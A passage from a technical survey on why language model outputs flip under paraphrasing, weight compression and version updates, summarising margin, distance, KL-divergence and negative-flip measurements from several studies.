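The number of changed characters doesn't determine an edit's effect either. A model processes tokens, and a typo may turn one familiar token into several fragments. Each fragment has its own internal representation, and later tokens can attend to all of them, so the edit's effect spreads to other positions and grows or shrinks from layer to layer.

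Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, relate this internal change to the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states at the end of two prompts with the same meaning, measured at the same layer. The gradient g is the list of slopes that describes how the log-probability of a chosen next token responds to each number in the hidden state. To a first approximation,

change in log-probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

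The dot product equals the length of g, times the distance between the two states, times the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so

|change in log-probability| ≤ (length of g) × (distance between h₀ and h₁)

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, putting the same questions into 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the templates grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to keep the bound from rising.

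They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves the vectors for pictures of the same class closer together as it processes them. The comparison is uneven, because they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Some of the growth may come from vectors getting longer from layer to layer. They also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently made the output less sensitive to the template and is better evidence that the distance matters.

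The type of edit also affects how far the hidden state moves. On open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B the most, followed by errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation. Replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it the least. This matches the *Brittlebench* results, where word-level edits lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrases did.

### Bounding a change is not predicting a flip

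The actual change can be small even when the bound is large. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, which allows the token's probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But if the hidden state moves at a right angle to the gradient, the first-order change is zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which would give a change of only 0.13. Real edits don't move the hidden state in random directions, so the size of the first-order change could be anywhere from 0 to 7.

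The bound also tracks the log-probability of a single token, whereas a flip depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens. The first-order formula ignores curvature, which may matter a great deal over a distance of 70, so the true change can exceed the bound. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. Within each series, models with a higher average bound tended to give more inconsistent answers, as measured by the score from *ProSA*. The bound may therefore help to compare related models, but it does not identify which prompts will flip.

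Hu and colleagues tried to turn the same approximation into a prediction. For each wrong option they estimated the margin after rewriting as

new margin ≈ original margin + (gradient of the margin) · (change in the hidden state)

and expected a failure when the estimate fell below zero for any wrong option. They measured the hidden state of Qwen3-32B at layer 32 of 64. The formula predicted a flip for only one of the 2,394 rewrites, although 193 failed. Ranking the rewrites by how close they came to the predicted flip gave an AUROC of 0.683, considerably worse than the original margin alone.

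A later experiment suggests why. On 601 rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading, Hu and colleagues processed the original prompt but replaced the layer 54 hidden state at its last position with the one from the rewrite. This moved the margin by 0.90 on average, and the gradient's prediction was off by 0.18. Rewriting the whole prompt moved the margin by 1.15 on average, and this movement differed from the effect of the replacement by 0.39. So the curvature caused some error, but leaving out the other positions in the prompt caused more.

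The gradient was much more useful this late in the network. Adding it to the other measurements raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though only 14 rewrites failed, so the perfect score is fragile. The method also requires the correct answer and both versions of the prompt.

### Adding the size and growth of the internal change

After the linear account failed, Hu and colleagues used two simpler measurements together with the original margin. The first is the distance between the hidden states of the original and rewritten prompts at one layer. The second is the factor by which that distance grows by a later layer, which is 1.5 if it goes from 60 to 90. They fitted a logistic regression, which converts these measurements into a probability of failure, and tested it on questions and a type of rewrite that they had left out of the fitting.

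| Measurements | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The distance is especially informative for comparing rewrites of the same question, where the margin is useless. Hu and colleagues formed 625 pairs, each with one failing and one successful rewrite of a question. The failing rewrite had the larger distance in 68% of pairs and the larger growth in 78%. Combining the two measurements identified the failing rewrite 81% of the time, compared with 62% using only the type of rewrite.

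The margin is available from the original prompt before anyone writes a paraphrase, but the distance and growth can be measured only when the model processes the paraphrase. In Qwen3-32B, they worked best between layers 52 and 54, and at layer 40 they added no predictive power beyond the margin. By layer 54 the model has completed most of the computation, and running the last ten layers would reveal the actual answer, so the result is better understood as an explanation of failures than as a way to avoid testing.

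Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same MMLU results, which may have inflated the scores. They later applied the fixed formula to rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions, selected without looking at the answers, and the formula scored 0.905, compared with 0.740 for the margin alone. On ReClor, however, the formula scored 0.926, below the margin's 0.956. Only 15 ReClor rewrites failed, so it is uncertain which predictor is better there.

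Some rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the question. When an AI system screened a sample of 600 rewrites, it rejected every example from three of the six types, all three of which altered the sentence structure. The failure rate was 8.6% among the accepted rewrites, slightly higher than the 7.4% among the rejected ones, and the formula's AUROC was still 0.953. Changes in meaning therefore probably do not explain the main result, although no independent human reviewer checked the screening.

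The experiment on new questions also provides the clearest evidence about near-ties. The failing rewrites came from questions with an average original margin of 6.08, compared with 10.78 for the others. The smaller margin suggests fragility only by comparison, because at 6.08 the correct letter is still about 440 times as probable as its closest rival. No rounding error in the experiments described earlier came close to reversing a lead that large.

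### Why the direction of the change matters

Two rewrites can move the hidden state equally far and still lead to different answers. To test the effect of direction, Hu and colleagues took 72 failing rewrites and moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back toward the state from the original prompt. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases and raised the margin by 2.15 on average. Moves of the same length in random directions restored it in 2.8% of cases and raised the margin by 0.01.

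That comparison has a weakness, because moving back toward the original state also reduces the distance between the two states, while a random move does not. Hu and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which every distance stayed the same. They took the change in the difference between the original and rewritten prompts from layer 52 to layer 54, and split it into a part along the existing difference and a part at right angles to it. The final distance depends only on the sizes of the two parts, so turning the second part to another perpendicular direction doesn't affect the distance or its growth.

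They gave each of 44 failing rewrites the right-angled direction from a successful rewrite of the same question. The correct answer returned in 33 cases, or 75%. Random directions restored it about 39% of the time, which suggests that the original direction was unusually harmful. Giving successful rewrites the direction from a failing one made 34% of them fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Distance and growth were the same in each comparison, so they cannot fully explain why an answer changes.

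In Gemma 4 31B, shrinking the distance was not enough to restore correct answers. Hu and colleagues altered the hidden state at layer 38 and measured how much the distance had shrunk by layer 45. Some edits that shrank it more restored fewer correct answers.

The moves back toward the original state used a separate direction for each rewrite, and the exchanged directions came from other rewrites of the same question, so these experiments do not identify a single direction that would repair failures in general. In another experiment, on ReClor, Hu and colleagues rotated the answer options and kept only the questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in all four orders before rewriting. Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 failed in at least one order.

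| Orders in which the rewrite failed | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| One | 28 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 1 |
| All four | 0 |

Failures therefore usually depended on the combination of wording and option order, not on the wording alone. The question selection may exaggerate this, because it removed the questions on which the model was already unstable. Still, an evaluator who tests a paraphrase in one option order learns little about how it performs in the others.

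Corrections were specific in the same way. In these experiments, the researchers changed the output of one attention layer instead of the whole hidden state. A correction from the same question, in the same order, restored the right answer in 16 of the 37 failures. Corrections from other questions with the same correct letter did so in 10 of 148 attempts, and random corrections never did. The harmful direction therefore depends on more than which letter is correct.

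### A confident answer that a paraphrase reversed

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report an extreme case in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They gave a chest X-ray to MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, and asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (an effusion is a buildup of fluid, here around the lungs). They then asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image.

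| Question | Margin of "yes" over "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there pleural effusion?" | 8.75 | Yes |
| "Is pleural fluid present?" | −0.625 | No |

At a margin of 8.75, "yes" is about 6,300 times as probable as "no", but after the paraphrase, "no" is nearly twice as probable as "yes". The two answers contradict each other, since an effusion consists of pleural fluid.

The paraphrase moved the margin by 9.375. That is about 250 times the typical shift of about 0.037 that Du and colleagues measured in the gap between two tokens when they changed TinyLlama's format from BF16 to FP16. It is also 25 times 0.375, the largest margin at which Khan and R saw rounding cause a first divergence. Logits in different models are not on exactly the same scale, but that could hardly account for so large a difference.

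The margin describes one prompt, and it may be completely different for another phrasing of the same question. Someone who started with the second wording would see a margin of 0.625 and have reason to doubt the answer, but they would see no warning if they started with the first.

Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the shift to a change inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into components called features. One feature had a value of 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. When they removed this difference, the margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer returned to "yes". This reversed 28% of the shift, while the same procedure on ten other features reversed 8% on average.

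In a larger study, *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) repeated the procedure on 158 cases in which a paraphrase had changed the answer. It recovered 44.8% of the margin on average and reversed the change in 23 cases, so the feature is one cause among several. What the feature represents is less certain, because the first paper links it to whether a question asks about the presence of a finding or about ruling it out, while *PSF-Med* links it to formal clinical phrasing. Questions beginning "Does this show" also activate it strongly in one paper and hardly at all in the other.

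The pleural effusion question is not typical, because the researchers picked it from cases where the answer had changed. On a separate set of 158 yes-or-no questions, paraphrasing moved the margin by 1.63 on average and changed 14.6% of the answers. That average shift is still more than 40 times the typical change from rounding.

*PSF-Med* covers 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. Across nine models, flip rates ranged from 3% to 37%. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while changing how a question asks about the presence of a finding, as in "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%. The general similarity between a question and its paraphrase barely helped predict whether the answer would change. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a separate language model to rate this similarity, with 1 meaning identical, and the average was 0.966 when the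 answer changed and 0.969 when it did not.

More stable answers were not always better. On questions about whether a finding was present, the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma flipped its answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain gray image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from relying on the question and making little use of the X-ray.

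### What "fragile because near-tied" explains

A given margin protects much less against rewording than against rounding. The table illustrates this with rough estimates of the chance that a shift in the margin puts the runner-up ahead. The estimates assume that shifts follow a normal distribution centered on zero and do not depend on the size of the margin. For rounding, the standard deviation is set to the typical shift of 0.037. For rewording, it is set to about 2.04, which corresponds to the average absolute shift of 1.63 in MedGemma-4B.

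| Original margin | Chance of a flip from rounding | Chance of a flip from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 0.3% | 48% |
| 1.00 | practically zero | 31% |
| 4.00 | practically zero | 2.5% |
| 8.75 | practically zero | 0.001% |

Rounding almost never flips the top token once the margin exceeds a few tenths of a logit. With rewording, the chance of a flip declines gradually over several logits, and no ordinary margin rules one out. This is consistent with the original margin's AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87, which is well above chance but leaves many failures unexplained.

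The calculation treats every rewording as a random draw, but the experiments on direction show that this is too simple. A given edit pushes a given question toward or away from a particular option, and the push can change when the options swap positions. The 0.001% in the last row is therefore how often cases like the pleural effusion question would occur if all shifts were typical, not an estimate of how often they do occur.

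Explaining a flipped answer by a near-tie can also be circular, because what counts as a near-tie depends on the disturbance. If a paraphrase can move a margin by 9.375, then a margin of 8.75 is a near-tie for that paraphrase, and calling the answer "near-tied" only restates that it flipped. A near-tie explains the flip only when there is an independent limit on how far the disturbance can move the margin. Measurements of rounding noise provide such a limit in practice, but nobody has established one for paraphrases.

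A small margin is a good reason to distrust an answer, but even an answer with a large margin may change when the prompt is reworded. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to run the reworded prompts, preferably with the options in several orders. Some evaluators also average the results over many paraphrases.

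## Experiments with compressed copies of a model

Compression changes a model's weights while the prompt stays the same. The two main methods are quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Researchers can increase compression step by step, unlike rewording, and count the flips at each level.

In a simple 4-bit scheme, a group of weights shares one step size, and the software rounds each weight to a multiple of it. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The copy takes up about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit model. The rounded weights are the same on every run, so a compressed copy can reproduce its own output as reliably as the original can. The experiments measure how often that output matches the original's.

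### Steady accuracy, changed answers

Developers often accept a compressed copy if its benchmark accuracy has barely changed, but this check can miss changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit models with six kinds of quantized copy on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and calculated in 16, left nearly all answers unchanged.

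The reported count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, although the top option changes in those cases too. Including them would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%, so a reported 10% would become about 14%.

Compression can change a model's individual choices while leaving its accuracy almost the same. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested reward models, which score responses so that software can pick the better one. Compressing one of them to 4 bits moved its accuracy only from 88.41% to 88.38% but changed 119 of its 2,985 choices, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, likewise found that behavior changed while accuracy held steady in copies with 2 to 8 bits per weight.

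### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

On a test with four options, one would expect compression to turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to three other options, only one of which is right. A good model also starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance through margins, which they measure as the gap in probability between the top two options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

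Suppose the model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates it loses about 33 right answers and changes about 46 wrong ones. If a third of the 46 land on the right option, it gains 15, and accuracy falls by 1.7 points. If right and wrong answers had both changed at the overall rate of 7.9%, the model would have lost 51 and gained 9, and accuracy would have fallen by 4.2 points. The difference in margins thus removes more than half of the expected loss. Dutta and colleagues add that changed answers land on the right option more often than they would by chance, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half of the 46 land on the right option, accuracy falls by 0.9 points.

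Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right do not always balance. In the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, one 4-bit format made 265 right choices wrong and only 101 wrong choices right, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. About 25% of this model's choices had narrow margins, within twice the standard deviation of the compression noise, compared with 7% for a related model with 8 billion parameters. Across all the reward models, at least 89% of the flips had margins within that range.

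### Counting changed tokens

A reader who wants identical text needs to know how many tokens change rather than how many benchmark answers change. Felicio counted the changed tokens for 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of change were three methods of quantizing weights, three methods of pruning them, quantizing the KV cache, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights.

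For each model and type of text, Felicio fixed a reference text, usually one that the original had generated by greedy decoding, and compared the original with each altered copy under teacher forcing. At every position, Felicio recorded whether the top token differed and how large the total variation and the KL divergence were, then averaged both measures over all positions. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the copy's, the formula at one position is

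KL divergence = Σᵥ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.04 would therefore typically change the top token at about 4% of positions. This estimate requires no constant fitted to the data.

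The half-gap bound on total variation does not explain the ratio, because it would allow far more flips. A case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio should be near 1. A small shift in the margin changes the leader's probability by p × (1 − p) times the shift. If margins are spread evenly, with density ρ(0), the average over all of them is

total variation ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × (mean shift in the margin)

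because the area under p × (1 − p), as the margin runs from zero to infinity, is exactly ½. The right-hand side is the same as in the formula for the flip rate.

In real text, large margins are rarer than an even spread implies, which lowers the total variation relative to the flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises it. These two effects largely offset each other in Felicio's data.

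### Why flips follow the square root of KL divergence

KL divergence behaves differently. Suppose "eggs" and "butter" are the only two candidates, with a margin of 0.10, and compression shrinks the margin.

| Shift in the margin | Total variation | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.00020 | 0.014 |
| 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.00080 | 0.028 |

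Each doubling of the shift doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence, because gains and losses almost cancel in the KL formula. With a shift of 0.04, "eggs" loses probability and contributes +0.01008, while "butter" gains probability and contributes −0.00988. These sum to 0.0002, and for small shifts the sum grows with the square of the shift.

The flip rate grows in proportion to the shift, so it grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Felicio fitted the exponent to the data and got values between 0.46 and 0.58, depending on the model and text, compared with a predicted 0.5. The relation held well up to a KL divergence of about 0.25. Above that, the flip rate increasingly exceeded the square-root prediction.

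Halving the flip rate requires cutting the KL divergence to about a quarter, so a reduction in KL divergence overstates the reduction in flips. Google trained some Gemma 3 models to tolerate 4-bit storage. Their 4-bit copies had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

### Why the same KL divergence can mean different numbers of flips

Multiplying the square root of a KL divergence by a conversion factor gives the flip rate. Across Felicio's combinations of model and text, this factor ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flip.

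Most of this variation comes from averaging the KL divergence over all tokens before taking the square root. The number of flips depends instead on the square roots at individual tokens. Suppose that every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text 16 tokens out of 100 have 0.0625 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.10 in the first and 0.04 in the second, so the second text should have about 60% fewer flips.

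School mathematics solutions resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and most of the change occurs at a few of them. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text. How unevenly the change is spread across tokens accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor. Total variation distance avoids this problem because it needs no square root.

KL divergence still ranks copies well when the original model and the text are the same. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2% of comparisons. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of comparisons, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

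When compression is mild, as in an 8-bit copy, exact ties could cause a large share of the flips. Rounding weights to 8 bits produced a median KL divergence of 0.0009, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 0.4% to 1.7%. The median rate of exact ties in BF16 is 1.16%, so reversing half of them would flip 0.58% of tokens.

### Predictions made in advance

Felicio also wrote down predictions, with pass marks, before generating new data. The first test used Python code written by eight of the models already studied.

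| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL divergence to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation is 0.44 to 0.51 times the average square root of KL at each token | 4 of 8 |
| The KL conversion factor, predicted from how unevenly KL is spread, is within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression stays within 5.5% of one shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

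The range allowed for the total variation ratios was generous, and the measured ratios fell in a much narrower one, from 0.98 to 1.05. The last prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the earlier results would have met it. Even so, deviations from the shared KL curve were about three times as large on code as before. The deviations stayed small when measured against total variation instead, with a median of 2.7%.

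The second test covered three new models on four kinds of text. It included copies that ran in real compressed formats, whereas most of the main study had simulated them. In 37 of the 38 cases with real formats, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the expected range. On code, however, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for a second model, both below the registered minimum of 0.99.

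Felicio also used measurements from one kind of text to predict flips on another. The median error was 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL divergence. Total variation still missed the 10% target for Mistral-Nemo. The 8-bit format FP8 remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

### When probability moves without flips

An outside test shows that the ratio of flips to total variation depends on the kind of change made to the model. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. On familiar types of question, the median ratio was 0.92 when they rounded the weights but only 0.07 when they deleted layers.

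Deleting the top layers made the probabilities much flatter but mostly preserved their order. If the top token falls from 90% to 50% and nothing overtakes it, the total variation is 0.40 but the greedy choice stays the same. The flattening resembles dividing all the logits by a constant, and Khan and Tiwari could largely undo it with a single temperature setting. The ratio did not collapse this way when Felicio removed layers, so the result may be specific to this type of model.

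The original margin also predicted which decisions would flip less accurately as compression grew stronger, with an AUROC of 0.99 at 8 bits, 0.91 at 4 bits and 0.78 at 3 bits. At 3 bits, compression lowered the original choice's margin by about 1.2 on average. The density formula assumes that shifts toward a tie are no more common than shifts away from it, and that assumption fails here.

Decisions were much more fragile on unfamiliar questions. Only 4% of decisions on familiar material had margins below 1, compared with 59% on questions from public benchmarks. The same 4-bit copy flipped 4.3% of decisions on the familiar material and 21.4% on the benchmark questions. A flip rate measured on a vendor's test set may therefore be far lower than the rate on someone else's prompts.

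### Two copies that each disagreed on about 40% of tokens

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that copies of two models, compressed in different ways, coincidentally disagreed with their originals at nearly the same rate. A copy of Qwen3-14B with its KV cache (stored intermediate results) in FP8 disagreed on about 40% of tokens, and a copy of Qwen3-32B with 4-bit weights disagreed on 137 of 320, or 42.8%.

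Verma hypothesizes that disagreement saturates. In this account, the top two logits in mathematics and code are typically 1 to 3 apart. Once a disturbance is that large, every contested token becomes roughly a coin toss, and a larger disturbance adds little disagreement. The rate of disagreement would then depend on the text and not on the method of compression. Verma proposes testing this by comparing the distribution of margins with the distribution of shifts, but has not done so.

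When the top two tokens are nearly tied, whether compression changes the model's choice is close to a coin toss. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Among tokens with margins below 0.1, compression changed 47% in one model and 51% in the other.

It does not easily produce a rate of 40%, however. If contested tokens flip half the time and the others never do, 80% of tokens would have to be contested. In the small model that Khan and R studied, the median margin was 3.12, so only about half of the positions had margins below 3. If those were the contested ones, the rate would be about 25%.

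Felicio's data are a more direct test because they cover a wide range of disturbances. The first three rows below are estimates that combine the median KL divergence for rounded weights with the range of conversion factors. Felicio measured the last row directly, on a small group of extreme copies.

| Bits per weight | KL divergence | Tokens flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0009 | about 0.4% to 1.7% |
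| 4 | 0.108 | about 4% to 19% |
| 3 | 0.340 | about 8% to 33% |
| 2 | 8 to 18 | 94% to 100% |

The last row rules out a ceiling at 40%; flips level off near 100%. When the disturbance exceeds almost every margin, any of thousands of tokens can overtake the original top token, not just the runner-up, so it rarely stays first. There are no measurements between 3 and 2 bits, so flips might still rise more slowly around 40% on texts where few tokens have intermediate margins.

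Judging from Verma's own KL figures, compression also seems to have disturbed the logits much more than hypothesized. If no logit moves by more than 3, the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probabilities in the original and the compressed copy cannot exceed 6, so the KL divergence cannot either. But the average KL divergence was 7.61 for the FP8 cache and 6.86 for the 4-bit weights. At many positions that were not near-ties, the compressed copies must have given almost no probability to tokens that the originals strongly favored.

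The FP8 result may reflect a problem with one setup. *FP8-RL* (2026) found that a model trained with an FP8 cache closely matched the accuracy of one trained with BF16 throughout, which would be surprising if an FP8 cache normally changed 40% of tokens. That comparison used a different model and corrected for mismatches during training, so it does not prove that the setup was at fault.

Comparing separately generated texts could also inflate disagreement, but this is probably not the explanation, because *KV4-RL* (2026) and Verma's printed test code both give the two versions of the model identical text.

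The two rates also match only loosely. Even if the 320 tokens were independent, the true rate for the 4-bit copy could be from about 37% to 48%. The two copies came from different models, and the 4-bit copy used FP16 while the original used BF16, a difference that Verma acknowledges may account for some of the disagreement. On this evidence, the shared 40% is more likely a coincidence than a general limit.

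### Replacing a model with a cheaper copy

At the flip rates estimated for 4-bit copies, few long outputs would exactly match the original model's. Felicio recommends counting flips directly on the intended prompts whenever both models are available, because this takes no more computation than measuring a divergence. Total variation is mainly useful for reading other people's reports. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how many decisions will change. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, 4-bit rounding changed 76% of decisions with one step size for each weight matrix, but only 5.5% with a separate step size for each group of 32 weights. A single step size has to cover the largest weight in the matrix, which makes it too coarse for most of the others.

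The count also needs a baseline, because software changes cause flips too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured the effects of switching the serving program, restarting it and changing the batch size. All the 4-bit copies altered more decisions than these changes did. For a 27-billion-parameter model, however, the effect of an 8-bit copy was indistinguishable from that of switching serving programs.

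### Agreement with the original and quality

Two compressed copies of a model can agree with the original equally often but differ greatly in quality. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. One scored 33.3 points lower than the original and the other 4.8 points higher.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate how many results change from whether the changes help. On a test of N questions,

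new score = old score + (changed results / N) × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of changes that go from wrong to right. If 60 of 1,000 results change and 31 of them are improvements, the score rises by 0.2 points. If only 12 are improvements, it falls by 3.6 points.

The experiments covered 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another. Across all the copies, higher KL divergence correlated with lower scores (−0.72 and −0.86). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. The share of matching top tokens was no better at ranking these copies. Each group had only 16 or 17 copies, so a weak relationship could have been missed. KL divergence still correlated with how many results changed, but not with whether the changes were improvements.

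This qualifies an argument by Dutta and colleagues, who found that copies with more flips also did worse in open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4. A high flip rate is a useful warning because large departures from the original are usually harmful. But when several copies are all close to the original, the one with the fewest flips isn't reliably the best.

The harmful changes follow a pattern. A flip usually promotes the runner-up token, which may be a mistake the original model already made occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this in compressed agents that call software tools. Gemma 4 already tended to invent plausible tool names. Compression made it do so more often, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

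How much a flip matters also depends on how people use the output. Shewale and colleagues used original and compressed reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Depending on the model and method, compression changed the chosen solution on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, but changed the final answer on only 2.6% to 9.6%, because many candidate solutions reached the same result.

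## Observations of new model releases and hosted services

A compressed copy starts from the original's weights and changes each of them slightly. A new release comes from further training or from a separate training run, so its weights may have little in common with the old ones. Users of a hosted service often cannot see the model's weights and may not know that the weights have changed.

### Answers that an update breaks

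A negative flip is an item that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, brought this measure from image classification to language. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify text, and then replaced it with other models trained on the same data. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, a larger BERT was only 0.35 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one. Negative flips made up 2.82% of the items, so the larger model must have corrected about 3.2%.

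Retraining the same BERT with a different random seed caused negative flips, even though the seed changes only the random starting point of the final stage of training. Negative flips made up 2% to 4.4% of items on six of seven tests, and 11.4% on the seventh, which has only about 300 items.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (*MUSCLE*, 2024) found the same pattern in larger models. For each task, they trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for Llama 1 and another for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the items were negative flips. Negative flips were rarer when the new version was much better. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy on the same test rose from 32% to 70%, and 2.5% of the items were negative flips.

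To reduce the flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a second adapter for the new version. They pulled its probabilities toward the old version's wherever it predicted the wrong token in the training text, and toward the new version's everywhere else. For the Llama update, negative flips on HellaSwag fell from 10.27% to 6.10%. The adapter also made about a quarter fewer errors overall, which explains part of the improvement. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%.

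### Five updates and six benchmarks

If flips came mainly from near-ties, the old version's margins should predict which of its correct answers will become wrong in a new release. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this on five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice test MMLU.

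| Update | Release dates | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Sept 2024, Apr 2025 | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Apr 2024, July 2024 | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Dec 2023, May 2024 | +1.8 points | 28.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | June 2024, Sept 2024 | +8.2 points | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Apr 2024, June 2024 | +14.2 points | 24.7% |

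The last column gives flips as a share of the answers the old version got right, whereas Xie and colleagues and Echterhoff and colleagues divided by all items. In the first update, the new version got 365 of the 1,245 questions the old version had answered correctly wrong, which is 12.2% of all 3,000 questions.

Sheng and Lu used six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (448 questions) for multiple choice, GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000) for mathematics, and HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (500) for programming. They examined the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger. All these models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, and none used a separate reasoning phase, so the flip rates may not hold for current leading models.

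Each version answered every item once with greedy decoding. Sheng and Lu treated these answers as reproducible and did not check whether a version's answers changed under different arithmetic, so rounding may have caused some of the flips in the long answers. When Du and colleagues changed only the number format, Qwen2.5-3B's results changed on 19 of 100 GSM8K problems.

### What the margin adds to confidence

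For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu read the logits of the option letters at the answer position and defined the margin as the gap between the top two. They defined confidence as the top option's probability after a softmax over the options alone. For generated text, they measured confidence as the average log-probability of the output tokens and did not define a margin.

Their main test was whether a measurement improves on the new version's confidence. They fitted one logistic regression to that confidence alone and another to confidence plus the extra measurement, then compared the AUROCs on held-out items. The table shows the MMLU-Pro results, using only questions the old version got right.

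| Update | Old margin alone | New confidence alone | Effect of adding old margin | Effect of adding new margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.809 | 0.85 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 0.828 | 0.83 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 0.765 | 0.82 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 0.760 | 0.83 | −0.025 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 0.735 | 0.83 | −0.048 | −0.002 |

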